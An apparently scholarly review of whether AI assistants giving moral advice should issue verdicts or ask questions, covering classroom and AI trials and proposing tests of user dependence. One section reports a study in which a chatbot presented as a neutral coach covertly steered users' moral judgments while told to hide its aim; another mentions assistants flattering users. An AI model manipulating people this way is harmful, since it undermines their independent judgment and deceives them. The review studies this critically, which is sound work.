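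> I won't settle this for you with a yes or no, because people who know the same facts disagree about it. But I can tell you where they disagree. If you think animal suffering matters a lot, and you can eat well without meat, it's hard to defend buying it from farms where the animals suffer for most of their lives. It's less clear whether it's wrong to kill an animal that has had a good life. Do you think it is?

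She gets a definite answer about one common kind of meat, and she can see which belief it depends on. The assistant also says openly that it is holding something back and why. A poor reply would be:

> Yes, it's wrong. Eating meat causes suffering that you could easily avoid, so you should stop.

The reason is serious, and some readers will think the verdict is correct. But it doesn't account for animals that haven't suffered or people who can't easily live without meat. The trolley experiments also suggest that many users would adopt whichever answer they got and believe it had always been their view. "That's a personal choice" would be no better, because it implies that eating meat is permissible while appearing to leave the question open.

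This case also exposes a difficulty, which is that the procedure itself relies on a moral judgment about whose interests count. The first question is whether someone could come to serious harm, and a vegan would say that animals count and that farms are harming them now. The farming question reaches the third step only because the procedure doesn't treat farm animals the way it treats the friend at the party. A designer can't avoid making such a judgment, but she can say in the assistant's published rules whose interests it will always speak up for and whose it will treat as a matter of debate, so that people who disagree know what to object to.

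## What happens when an assistant questions instead of telling

One reason for an assistant to ask a user what she thinks before giving a verdict is that working through one moral problem should make her a better judge of the next. Teachers rely on the same idea when they have students discuss moral dilemmas. Researchers have measured the effect of such lessons for decades, and their results provide a benchmark for the few recent trials of AI.

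### Discussing dilemmas in the classroom

*Does Moral Education Improve Moral Judgment?* (Schläfli, Rest and Thoma, 1985) combined 55 studies of programmes for school pupils, university students and adults. All of them used the Defining Issues Test, in which people read dilemmas and say which considerations matter most to the decision. People who give more weight to matters of principle score higher. Discussing dilemmas raised scores modestly, and programmes lasting about 3 to 12 weeks worked best.

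*Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* reports that programmes built on discussion or self-reflection had effects of 0.36 to 0.41 standard deviations, compared with 0.09 for academic subjects such as law and social studies. An effect of 0.4 puts the average participant ahead of about 66% of people who didn't take part. Adults aged 24 and over gained more than younger people, perhaps partly because more of them had volunteered.

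This test measures something close to moral understanding, since people take it alone and it uses dilemmas the teacher hasn't resolved for them. But they only have to pick good considerations from a list, which is easier than thinking of them. The scoring also favours some kinds of moral reason over others, so a person could understand her own situation well and still get a middling score.

*Education is Effective in Improving Students' Ethical and Moral Outcomes* (Basarkod, Cahill and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 66 randomised trials with 9,978 students. Students who had ethics lessons did 0.54 standard deviations better than control groups. That figure combines moral judgment with sensitivity, motivation and character, so it isn't an estimate of understanding alone. Lessons that included discussion worked better than lessons that only passed on information, and 38 studies comparing two ways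 of teaching ethics supported this. A later version of the review covers 92 trials. According to CathNews, an Australian news site, it found no clear evidence that lectures or readings work by themselves.

*Improving children's collective and individual moral reasoning through small-group discussions* (2026) is the best recent test of what children can do alone. Gasser, Preisig and colleagues randomly assigned 41 Swiss classrooms, with 704 children aged about ten, either to their usual language lessons or to a year of discussing four books about children who exclude others. Teachers in the discussion classes learned to hand control to the pupils, who practised asking open questions, giving reasons and challenging one another.

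The children also wrote essays on stories in which fairness conflicted with loyalty to friends. By the end of the year, those in the discussion classes gave 1.67 times as many moral justifications as those in the other classes. Their odds of reaching a higher level of justification, such as weighing fairness and loyalty together, roughly doubled. Giving such justifications is close to two of the abilities Hills describes, explaining a verdict in one's own words and handling a similar case. However, the researchers counted the kinds of reasons children gave and didn't assess whether their conclusions were right.

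Besides being asked questions, pupils in a classroom discussion hear one another's verdicts and have to answer them. Even so, *Online dilemma discussions as a method of enhancing moral reasoning*, a study of graduate students in health and social care, concludes that small-group discussions may need supplementing. It recommends that students hear more sophisticated arguments than their own group produces, and suggests teaching them some philosophical perspectives directly. The classroom evidence therefore supports arguing with other people much more than it supports using an assistant that asks questions and never says what it thinks.

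Better scores don't guarantee better conduct either. Heynen, Hoogsteder and colleagues (2023), in *Effectiveness of Moral Developmental Interventions for Youth Engaged in Delinquent Behavior*, found that programmes aimed at moral judgment improved it by 0.39 standard deviations but had almost no effect on reoffending (0.03). Katsarov, Andorno and colleagues (2022), in *Effective Strategies for Research Integrity Training*, reviewed 30 studies of research integrity training and concluded that researchers should examine each learning outcome separately. A user could likewise get better at explaining why promises matter and still break one by selling the laptop to the stranger.

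### Twelve minutes on intellectual humility

Mahjabin and Baten (2026), in *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, ran a randomised trial with 400 adults in the United States. Half talked with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for 12 minutes about intellectual humility, which is the recognition that one's beliefs may be wrong. They explained the idea in their own words, applied it to scenarios, and then came up with their own examples. At each turn the model responded briefly and asked one open question. The other half chatted with the model for the same length of time about health care, firefighters, or whether cats are better than dogs.

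Participants rated themselves on six statements, such as "I reconsider my opinions when presented with new evidence." On a 7-point scale, the average rose by 0.26 in the humility group and 0.07 in the other group. The difference was 0.19 points, or 0.46 standard deviations, and was still 0.19 points two weeks later. About 14.5% of the humility group improved by more than measurement error would explain, compared with 4.5% of the other group.

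The effect is about as large as that of classroom dilemma discussion, but the outcome is much further from moral understanding, because participants did not judge any moral cases. The model also taught them that humility means knowing the limits of one's knowledge, being open to other views and revising beliefs on good evidence, and the six statements describe much the same things. After spending 12 minutes thinking of examples in which humility helps, participants would know which answers looked good, and might still remember two weeks later.

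The trial can't show that questions work better than a short lecture on humility, because the comparison group learned nothing about humility. Mahjabin and Baten acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the questions from that of the staged lesson.

More humility would help a user as overconfident as Peter, but it could make an anxious user easier to talk out of a promise she has rightly decided to keep.

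### Socratic dialogue about politics

*Beyond argumentation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, reports two preregistered experiments with 5,000 participants. In a Socratic dialogue, an AI asked people to set out arguments supporting their position on a contentious political issue. In the first experiment, which asked whether to regulate guns on mental health grounds, people with extreme views moved towards the middle after the dialogue, compared with groups that wrote reflectively, had an AI help them manage their emotions, or had an AI correct their grammar.

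The comparison with reflective writing is more informative than one with a chat about pets, because the people who wrote also had to think about the issue. The dialogue therefore seems to have added something to thinking alone.

A second experiment compared Socratic dialogue with grammar correction on abortion, handguns and voter ID. As in the first experiment, people with extreme views became more moderate. They also gave more money across party lines and were less likely to endorse extreme comments, so the effect wasn't limited to how they rated their own views.

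A more moderate view doesn't always reflect better understanding, though. Someone may move towards the middle on abortion because she has seen a consideration she had missed, or because she has lost confidence in a view she was right to hold. The transcripts offer some evidence for the first explanation, since the shift was associated with considering more alternative perspectives. But it wasn't associated with better arguments, which is disappointing if the aim is to improve people's reasoning.

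The effects only partly lasted for a month and barely spread to issues people hadn't discussed. A general improvement in reasoning should have spread further. For example, a conversation about abortion should also have improved someone's judgment about handguns, unless it had taught her only about abortion.

Participants in the Socratic dialogue felt about as much in control as those in the other groups, and the paper suggests their autonomy was therefore preserved. That may be true, but feeling in control is weak evidence of autonomy. The people whose views changed most had little initial confidence and readily followed cues from political elites, so some of them may have been looking for a hint about what to think and found one in the questions.

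### Supportive and contrarian teammates

An assistant can also question people while they argue with one another. *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that gave 217 university students a dilemma about how to program a self-driving car. The car could protect its passenger, swerve to save ten pedestrians, or choose at random. Each student answered alone, discussed the problem for ten minutes in a group of three, and answered alone again.

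Some groups had three students. Others had two students and an AI based on GPT-5 that posed as a third. The AI was either supportive, responding warmly and looking for agreement, or contrarian, questioning ideas and raising alternatives. Fewer than three in ten participants with an AI in their group identified it.

When students worked with the supportive AI, an average of 86% of their claims came with reasons or acknowledged exceptions, compared with 77% with the contrarian AI, which questioned ideas, and 76% in all-human groups. Only the supportive AI's effect was statistically significant, and the evidence for it wasn't strong. Students may have explained themselves more with the supportive AI because they felt at ease or because they copied its way of talking.

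The students' second individual answers come closer to testing unaided moral reasoning. About one in five students changed their choice, with no significant difference between the groups. Having an AI in the group also made no clear difference to how many moral considerations students combined in their written explanations. The estimates slightly favoured both AIs but were too imprecise to rule out either no benefit or a useful one.

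The students also had only one ten-minute discussion, whereas the Swiss children had a whole year. And because the students answered the same dilemma twice, the experiment can't show whether they would have judged a new one better.

### Good questions without any users

*The Art of Midwifery in LLMs* (Wu, Wang and Liu, 2026) compared four ways an assistant might behave. The researchers told five models to act as a Socratic questioner, a comforting "guardian angel", a rational counsellor or a "virtue exemplar" that combined the other three. Following a script, a researcher then presented each model with a dilemma, resisted its first reply, and finally asked what it would choose. The six dilemmas included whether to report fraud at work and what to do about relying on AI for decisions.

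Coders scored the 360 replies from 1 to 7 on six qualities, including emotional recognition and support for the user's autonomy. The Socratic role had the highest average, 5.95, compared with 5.64 for the virtue exemplar. The exemplar ranked first overall only because the final formula penalised uneven scores.

The scoring also favoured Socratic replies from the start. One of the six qualities was neutrality about values, and a model could get full marks for it only by declining to give an opinion even when asked directly. An assistant that honestly answered "I'd report the fraud" would lose points.

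Wu and colleagues conclude that challenging people's assumptions triggered deep reflection better than going along with them. But the study had no real users, so it couldn't show that anyone reflected more deeply. The results show that a developer can give models noticeably different manners, but not which manner leaves people better at judging for themselves.

### A neutral coach with a hidden aim

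Questions can also be a way of steering people. Yue Teng and colleagues tried this in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. Their final sample was 53 young adults recruited at the University of Hong Kong, each of whom went through eight rounds:

1. The participant read about an act, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly. She rated how immoral it was from 1 to 9 and how much punishment it deserved.
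2. She talked to a chatbot for five minutes, speaking aloud and reading its replies. In four rounds they discussed the act, and in the other four they discussed something unrelated, such as cats and dogs.
3. She rated the act again, and said how likeable and convincing she had found the chatbot.

About two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight acts once more.

When the chatbot discussed the act, it secretly tried to change the participant's judgment. It tried to make her more lenient if her first rating was above 5 and stricter if it was below 5. If she chose 5, it picked a direction at random. Its instructions described it as an "empathetic ethics dialogue coach with neutral position" and forbade it to reveal which way it was pushing.

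The chatbot first asked the participant to describe the act in her own words and explain her rating. It then introduced considerations that favoured its side, "through questions and comparisons, without judging the user". To make her stricter, it could bring up foreseeable harm or the duties of someone's role. To make her more lenient, it could bring up pressure on the person or whether the damage was reversible. For example, it might ask about the manager either who else had deserved the promotion or what his family had expected of him. It also offered some common-sense principles, but it ended each turn with a question.

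The average immorality ratings moved in the direction it wanted:

| Conversation | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot pushed for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot pushed for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Unrelated chat (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The shifts were larger after two weeks, but the increase wasn't statistically significant. The result is better evidence that the new ratings lasted than that the chatbot's influence grew.

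Even that needs a qualification, because the chatbot nearly always pushed towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people rate the same act again. Teng and colleagues checked for this by looking at acts whose ratings had started on the same side of the scale but were followed by an unrelated chat. Just after the conversations, only the ratings the chatbot had tried to change had moved, so drift doesn't explain the immediate effect. But over the next two weeks, high ratings followed by an unrelated chat fell too, while those the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same. This narrowed the gap between them, which weakens the evidence for a lasting effect on leniency.

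There was also no comparison group that discussed the acts with a chatbot that had no hidden aim. In the political experiments, asking people to support their own position was enough to make extreme views more moderate, so five minutes of honest discussion might have had some of the same effect here. Choosing at random which way the chatbot steered each rating would have separated the effect of steering from the effect of talking.

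The sample is also small, especially the 26 people whom the chatbot tried to make stricter. Small studies that find significant effects often overestimate them. The researchers also chose acts that people find moderately immoral, so ratings had plenty of room to move. The result is weak evidence of how far a chatbot could shift someone's view of murder, or the views of older people or users elsewhere.

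But these weaknesses mostly concern how large the effect was, how long it lasted and how much of it was due to steering. Participants changed their judgments after talking to an assistant that presented itself as neutral and never told them what to think. So asking questions doesn't by itself protect a user's independence, because the assistant still chooses what she thinks about.

The considerations were often good, and people can be moved by a good point and still think for themselves. But the chatbot chose them based on the participant's first rating, regardless of the merits of the case. If she had rated the manager's act 4 instead of 6, she would have heard the opposite side. A participant who thought the chatbot was a neutral coach had no reason to allow for this, though she might have done so with an adviser that openly argued for leniency.

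Teng and colleagues also say that participants were unaware of the influence. They infer this because people found the steering chatbot about as likeable and convincing as the one that chatted about unrelated topics. That evidence is indirect, since someone can notice a leading question and still like whoever asked it. But it suggests that a company couldn't rely on satisfaction ratings to reveal that its assistant was steering people.

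The study didn't measure moral understanding, because participants never had to explain their new ratings or judge a new case. Their punishment ratings give a small hint about it. Someone who has come to see why an act is worse than she thought might be expected to want a harsher punishment, but the punishment ratings changed much less consistently than the immorality ratings. That may be because the chatbot's instructions targeted only immorality, or because people hadn't connected their new judgments with their other beliefs, which is Howell's worry about deference.

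### Giving advice only some of the time

An assistant could try to limit its influence by withholding some of its advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a series of personal finance decisions. One group got advice on every decision. The other used an AI that told them it advised selectively, although the researchers chose at random when it would stay silent. The advice was equally good in both groups, and participants never learned whether they or the AI had been right.

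When the AI sometimes withheld advice, people who considered themselves financially knowledgeable were more likely to accept the advice it did give, while those who didn't tended to accept it less. Wolczynski and colleagues explain the difference by the effort of repeatedly comparing the AI's view with one's own. Confident people got a rest from this effort when the AI withheld advice, but the others had to make a difficult decision without help.

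So staying silent on some questions can make an assistant more influential on the rest. That influence could be useful with someone like Peter, who might listen to an occasional warning about sexism but ignore constant ones. It would be harmful if the occasional verdict were wrong. In this experiment the advice was always appropriate, so accepting more of it was good, and exploratory results suggest that the confident group's decisions improved.

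These decisions were about money, and the outcome was whether people took advice, which is very different from moral understanding. The AI also offered nothing in place of the advice it withheld. A moral assistant that replaced some verdicts with good questions might not lose the trust of less confident users in the same way, but it might add to the effort that confident users found tiring.

### The comparison nobody has made

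No published trial appears to have given some people moral verdicts and others questions, then tested how well people in each group judged new moral cases on their own. Each AI experiment with real participants lacks at least one part of that comparison.

| Study | What the comparison group got | What the researchers measured afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Mahjabin and Baten | Unrelated chat | Self-rated humility |
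| *Beyond argumentation* | Reflective writing, or AI help with emotions or grammar | Political positions and related behaviour |
| Jin and colleagues | A human teammate instead of an AI | Choices and explanations on the same dilemma |
| Teng and colleagues | Unrelated chat | Ratings of the same acts |
| Wolczynski and colleagues | Financial advice every time | Acceptance of financial advice |

The experiments on AI moral advice have the opposite gap. Landes et al. and Krügel et al. gave people verdicts, with and without reasons. Neither gave a group only questions or tested anyone on a new case afterwards.

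The classroom studies come closest to testing questioning against telling, because some of them compared discussion with one-way teaching. But the students discussed ethics with classmates or heard lectures on it, whereas an assistant would either withhold its opinion or give a verdict on the user's own problem. Most of the successful programmes also lasted weeks or months, while the conversations with AI lasted five to 12 minutes.

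The result of the missing comparison is hard to predict. Suppose an assistant tells one user to keep her agreement with her uncle because he may have stopped looking for a laptop, and only asks another user in the same situation whether her uncle has made plans around the agreement. A month later, each gets a better offer for a spare room she has promised to a friend. The first might remember the reason she was given. The second might never have worked that reason out, but if she did, she might remember it better.

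## How to test whether a user understands or depends

To compare giving verdicts with asking questions, a researcher would need to measure four things: whether a user understands what matters in a case, how far the assistant's advice moved her, whether sound advice moved her more than unsound advice, and how well she later judges new cases without the assistant. Each needs its own measurement, since one user may follow advice closely because she understands the reasons for it, while another may ignore the same advice and judge badly.

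### Questions about the laptop

Hills's six abilities translate fairly directly into test questions. In this invented example, the participant reads about the seller, her uncle and the online buyer, says what the seller should do, and then answers the questions without an assistant.

| Ability | Question | What earns full marks |
|---|---|---|
| Following an explanation | "A friend says the seller should keep the deal because her uncle has stopped looking for a laptop. Which new fact would weaken this argument most?" | That he has found another laptop, not that the online buyer lives nearby |
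| Explaining in her own words | "The uncle asks why you think that. What do you tell him?" | A reason that bears on him or on the agreement |
| Getting from the reason to a verdict | "All you know is that she promised him the laptop and he is relying on her. What follows about selling it online?" | That this counts against selling, perhaps with exceptions |
| Doing so in a similar case | "Ana has promised Ben her van on Saturday, and he has asked two friends to help him move. Her sister now wants it for a day out. What follows?" | That Ben's plans count against giving it to her sister |
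| Getting from a verdict to the reason | "Suppose selling online would be wrong. What would make it wrong?" | The promise or the uncle's reliance on it, not the risk of meeting a stranger |
| Doing so in a similar case | "A plumber has agreed to come on Monday, and the customer has taken the day off. Suppose it would be wrong to take a better-paid job instead. What would make it wrong?" | The agreement or what the customer has given up because of it |

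Some of these questions mention the promise or the uncle's reliance, which gives away the answers to others, so the researcher should ask for explanations first.

The participant then judges changed versions of the story on a scale from −50 (sell online) to 50 (sell to the first buyer). In one version, the first buyer is a stranger, which removes the family tie but keeps the promise. In another, the buyer is still her uncle, but he has only said that he might be interested, so there is no promise. A third version changes only the laptop's colour, to show how much her ratings vary when nothing important has changed.

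Suppose two participants both say that the seller should keep the deal "because she promised". One rates the original story 40, the version where the buyer is a stranger 35, and the version without a promise 5, which fits her explanation. The other rates them 40, −20 and 38, so she seems to care that the buyer is family. She may have picked up her explanation from the assistant, or she may not know her own reasons. Either way, her explanation is a poor guide to how she will judge the next case.

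### Marking answers when people disagree

The laptop case has no official answer, so the scoring guide should give no marks for the verdict. Two raters who don't know which assistant a participant used could give each written explanation 0, 1 or 2 marks:

- 0 for a stock phrase or an irrelevant point: "She should keep the deal, because it's about integrity."
- 1 for a relevant feature without its significance: "She should keep the deal, because she promised."
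- 2 for saying how the feature affects someone in the case and what would change the verdict: "She can sell online if she rings him first and he really doesn't mind. If he's already given away his old computer, she should stick to the deal."

The last answer is more favourable to selling online than the other two, but it earns the most marks. Someone who thinks a better offer always releases people from informal agreements could also earn full marks if she recognises what the uncle could lose and explains why she doesn't think that loss decides the matter.

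On Hills's account, nobody can understand why an act is right if the act is in fact wrong, so a scoring guide that ignores verdicts doesn't quite measure moral understanding. It measures something closer to what Dishaw grants Anna, the journalist who sees most of what matters but may still decide wrongly. To test verdicts as well, the researcher could add a few cases on which almost everyone agrees, such as whether to break a promise to drive someone to hospital in order to go to a concert, and report those results separately.

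A participant with a good memory can earn two marks by repeating the assistant's explanation without understanding it. The version without a promise helps detect this, because "he was relying on your word" is no longer true. Raters can also compare her wording with the assistant's, but they shouldn't deduct marks for similarity alone, since people often learn a good reason by hearing it put well.

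Researchers shouldn't judge participants' understanding by explanations they wrote with the assistant's help. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had 211 undergraduates study an unfamiliar technical topic and write an essay about it, with or without access to AI. The two groups' essays were about equally good. A week later everyone wrote another essay without AI, and the students who had used it earlier wrote more clearly and kept closer to the question. The first essays hadn't shown this benefit, and essays written with AI could just as easily fail to show a loss.

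### Why not use an existing test

A researcher might prefer an established test to one built around a laptop. The best known is the Defining Issues Test, which the psychologist James Rest developed in the 1970s. Researchers have used it to measure the effect of discussing dilemmas in class. After each dilemma, the participant rates 12 considerations and ranks the four most important. Rest included some meaningless statements to catch people who choose whatever sounds impressive. A test of people who have been talking to a fluent assistant would benefit from similar statements.

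The test's reliability is respectable, usually in the high 0.70s or low 0.80s on a scale where 1 means no measurement error. If scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, a reliability of 0.8 means one person's score is typically off by about seven points. That is precise enough to compare large groups but too rough to tell whether a particular user has become dependent.

The Moral Competence Test, by the psychologist Georg Lind, comes closer to testing whether someone weighs reasons. Participants read two stories, one about workers who break into an office to find evidence against their managers and the other about a doctor who helps a dying patient die. They rate six arguments for and six against each decision. The score is the percentage of the variation in a person's ratings that depends on the level of reasoning in the arguments. People score high if they value good arguments on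 both sides, and low if they like every argument for their own side and dislike every argument against it.

Lind rejects the usual reliability statistics because they treat inconsistent answers as errors in the test, while he thinks inconsistency is information about the person. That is a fair point about what the score means, but a researcher still needs to know how much scores change between two sittings when nothing has happened in between. With only two stories, scores may change a lot. A pilot study could measure this.

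Even when they work as intended, both tests may fail to show whether a user understands or depends on an assistant. Like the other test, the Moral Competence Test has the weakness of supplying the considerations, and both rank them using ideas that go back to Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development, which not every moral philosopher would accept. They also measure a general ability that a few conversations about promises are unlikely to change. Neither shows whether a capable person still uses that ability when an assistant is available. The tests would be useful secondary outcomes in a trial lasting months.

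### How far the advice moved her

The simplest measure of influence is how often people's answers agree with the advice, but that counts people who would have given the same answer anyway. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two alternatives. "Switch fraction" is how often people change their first answer to match the advice. "Weight of advice" is how far they move towards it, which suits judgments on a scale:

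weight of advice = (final − initial) ÷ (advice − initial)

Suppose a participant first rates the laptop dilemma 20, leaning towards the uncle. The assistant recommends selling online, which counts as −50, and she changes her rating to −1. She has moved 21 of the 70 points between her first rating and the advice, so the weight is 0.3. A weight of 0 means she didn't move, and 1 means she adopted the advice completely. A negative weight means she moved away from the advice, as people did when the reasons involved sentient laptops.

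The advice also needs a position on the scale, because "I'd lean towards selling online" is weaker than "definitely sell online". The researcher should either have the assistant rate its advice or ask independent readers to do so. In the third study by Landes and colleagues, the average rating fell from 25.3 to 16.9 among people who read good reasons or none. If the advice counts as −50, its weight is about 0.11.

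The formula can give misleading results when someone already nearly agrees with the advice. A participant who starts at −45 and moves to the advised −50 has a weight of 1, although she moved only five points. Another who starts at 50 and moves to 40 has a weight of 0.1. Their average is 0.55, which makes the advice look very influential. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), a study of forecasts, compares such averages with a pooled regression, which counts people more heavily the further they start from the advice. For these two participants, the regression gives about 0.10. The researcher should choose a method before seeing the data, and leave out anyone whose first answer matched the advice, since the formula would divide by zero.

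People's ratings also drift without any advice. In the second study by Landes and colleagues, ratings moved by 18.5 points on average, counting movement in either direction, but the average movement towards the advice was only about 13 points. A group that rates the dilemma twice, with an unrelated task in between, would show how much of the movement is not due to advice.

A third rating can help separate deference from persuasion by reasons. After the participant has settled on −1, the researcher tells her that a coin toss decided which option the assistant would recommend. If she goes back to 13, she has undone 14 of the 21 points, so about two thirds of the assistant's influence rested on trust in it. She seems to hold the rest of her new view for other reasons. This estimate is rough because some people are embarrassed to change their minds twice, and others still half-believe things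 they know have been discredited. Her explanation of the final rating should help show why she kept part of the change.

### Whether she can tell good advice from bad

A low weight of advice isn't good in itself. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people follow AI advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. They excluded studies that recorded only how often people agreed with AI or switched to its answer, because good judgment and compliance can produce the same figures. They also warn that ratings of trust don't show whether people rely on AI appropriately.

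For moral advice, a simple measure of calibration is the weight of sound advice minus the weight of unsound advice. With invented figures for two groups, it looks like this:

| Group | Weight of sound advice | Weight of unsound advice | Average weight | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Cautious | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

The cautious group follows the assistant half as much, but is much better at telling when to follow it. A group that adopted all of the advice or none of it would have a calibration of 0.

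Better calibration doesn't guarantee better decisions, though. Suppose 90% of the assistant's advice is sound, and good and bad advice pull equally far in opposite directions. The eager group then moves a net 0.49 of the available distance in the right direction, compared with about 0.40 for the cautious group, which misses out on a lot of good advice. If only 60% of the advice is sound, the cautious group does better, moving a net 0.23 compared with the eager group's 0.16. The two groups do equally well when about 73% is sound.

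So a company could reduce users' deference and leave them with worse judgments. A stern warning about AI might cut both weights to 0.05. Users would then look very independent, but an overconfident user like Peter, who can't recognise sexism, would largely ignore the one adviser that might have corrected him. Researchers should always report the quality of users' final judgments alongside the calibration score.

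Making more correct decisions doesn't necessarily mean that people have become more discerning. If an AI is usually right, they can improve their score just by following it more often. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, gave 240 people AI advice about used-car prices that was right 75% of the time. Some participants also saw separate assessments based on the car's photos and its specifications. Those who did relied on the AI somewhat more appropriately, though the improvement narrowly missed statistical significance, and they were no better at spotting its mistakes. They followed the advice more when the two assessments agreed, even though agreement didn't make it any more likely to be right.

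Moral advice can't be checked against a known answer, as an estimate of a car's price can. To avoid relying on a disputed verdict, the researcher can make advice unsound by basing it on a mistake about the story. For example, the assistant might say that the uncle has already agreed to release the seller, when he hasn't. The advice should otherwise be fluent, because almost anyone can reject obviously absurd advice. Sound and unsound advice should each favour the uncle half the time. Otherwise, a participant who always sides with him will look well calibrated.

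Some of the unsound advice should also support what the participant already thinks. Park and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people scrutinise an AI's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion. Weight of advice doesn't work here because her view already matches or nearly matches the advice, but the researcher can ask how confident she is before and after reading it. If a false claim that the uncle doesn't mind makes her more confident about selling online, she has missed a kind of flattery that real assistants produce.

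### Taking the assistant away

The most direct test of dependence is to take the assistant away and give participants new cases, since they could answer old ones by repeating what the assistant said. The test also needs a comparison group that never had the assistant. Nearly everyone does worse without a useful tool, so a drop in performance shows that the assistant was helping, but not that using it did any harm.

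Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, sets out a protocol for AI tools that help people check factual claims, and most of it carries over to moral questions. He distinguishes how much a tool improves performance while people have it from how using it affects their later performance without it. Researchers measure the immediate improvement, which he calls the tool-removal cost, by giving people the tool for some randomly chosen items and not others. He stresses that this doesn't measure dependence. They measure the later effect by comparing earlier use of the tool with some other way of spending the time.

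He proposes two comparison groups, one that practises on similar items without AI and another that spends the same time on something unrelated. In a moral version, researchers would randomly assign participants to four groups:

1. An assistant gives them a verdict with reasons on each practice case.
2. An assistant asks for their view and questions it, then gives its own.
3. They work through the same cases without an assistant.
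4. They do an unrelated task, such as planning a holiday.

Participants take one test before the practice, one straight after it and one some weeks later, all without AI. The test cases should differ more and more from the practice ones. A case about a promised bicycle is close to the laptop case, and one about a promise to keep a secret is further away. A third case, further still, is about a parent who has driven a neighbour's child to school all year without promising to, and wants to stop tomorrow. A participant who has learned only "keep your promises" will have little to say about this last case, while one who understands why reliance matters will see that the neighbour needs some warning.

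The results might look like this. The figures are invented and show the average percentage of available marks.

| Group | Before | During practice | Same day, no assistant | Six weeks later, no assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts with reasons | 50 | 80 | 47 | 46 |
| Questions, then a verdict | 50 | 72 | 61 | 60 |
| Practice alone | 50 | 56 | 58 | 57 |
| Unrelated task | 50 | – | 51 | 50 |

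The verdict group scores highest with its assistant and lowest without it, so a company that looked only at the practice scores would choose the wrong design. Most of the group's fall from 80 to 47 comes from losing the assistant's help, so the fall itself doesn't show dependence. People who had never used an assistant also scored about 50.

The right comparison depends on the question. After six weeks, the verdict group is 11 points behind the people who practised alone, so by using the assistant they missed practice that would have helped. They are also four points behind the people who did something unrelated, which suggests that the assistant left them worse off than not using it at all. If they had scored 50 instead of 46, the assistant would have taught them nothing but done no harm.

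A user can also become dependent by no longer trying, so the researcher should count blank answers and answers such as "I'd ask the assistant". The final test could end with a few easy cases on which participants are allowed but not required to consult an assistant. If someone judges a case correctly by herself and then asks for a verdict on the nearly identical bicycle case, she can still judge such cases but may have lost the habit of doing so.

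Asking participants how well they did is a poor substitute for testing them. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who had played a game with AI help weren't reliably better at it afterwards, but they rated their unaided performance higher than people who had never had help rated theirs. Those who did better with help also tended to do worse without it.

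### What happened in schools

Education researchers have already run such experiments. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known one, in which nearly a thousand high-school students had access to AI mathematics tutors. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes four 90-minute sessions at a large school in Turkey. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely matched a practice problem.

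The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to practise in one of three ways. Some students had only their books and notes. Others had "GPT Base", which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. The rest had "GPT Tutor", which had the teachers' solutions and a list of common mistakes, and had instructions to give hints without revealing the answer. The estimates imply these average scores:

| Group | Practice | Exam without AI |
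|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17% (about five percentage points). GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127%, but its users did about as well on the exam as students who had practiced with their books. GPT Tutor's restrictions therefore prevented the harm, but the higher practice scores didn't mean that students had learned more mathematics.

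The message students most often sent to GPT Base was "What is the answer?" When the researchers asked it the same thing, it was right only 51% of the time. The researchers still think students did worse mainly because they used it as a crutch, not because its mistakes misled them. Students with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor overestimated how well they had done on the exam.

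Liu, Christian and colleagues (*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, 2026) found a similar loss in adults using a newer model. In their experiments with 1,222 people, some participants solved fraction problems with GPT-5 and then lost access to it without warning. In the first experiment, these participants solved 57% of the final problems, compared with 74% for people who had worked without AI throughout.

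Part of that gap came from how the researchers excluded people. They dropped anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems, but people with AI could pass by copying its answers. This removed 43 of the 163 people without AI but only six of the 191 with it, so more weak students stayed in the AI group. A second experiment used a test taken before anyone had AI to decide whom to exclude, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%, which was still statistically significant. Researchers running a moral version of the experiment could easily make the same mistake by excluding people who gave poor explanations during practice, since the assistant would have written some of the good ones.

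In the second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. But participants chose how to use the AI, so those who wanted answers may have been less motivated from the start. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) found the same pattern with logic puzzles. People who asked for AI help did worse once it was gone, and their scores with AI overestimated how well they would do alone.

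Other experiments have found the opposite. In Contractor and Reyes's study, students who had used an ordinary, unrestricted chatbot scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test taken without it, both immediately and a week later. Contractor and Reyes also pooled 13 experiments and found an average gain of 0.18 standard deviations, though the result for Bastani and colleagues' GPT Base was −0.19. They suggest that learners tend to do worse when AI does the practice for them and better when it coaches them.

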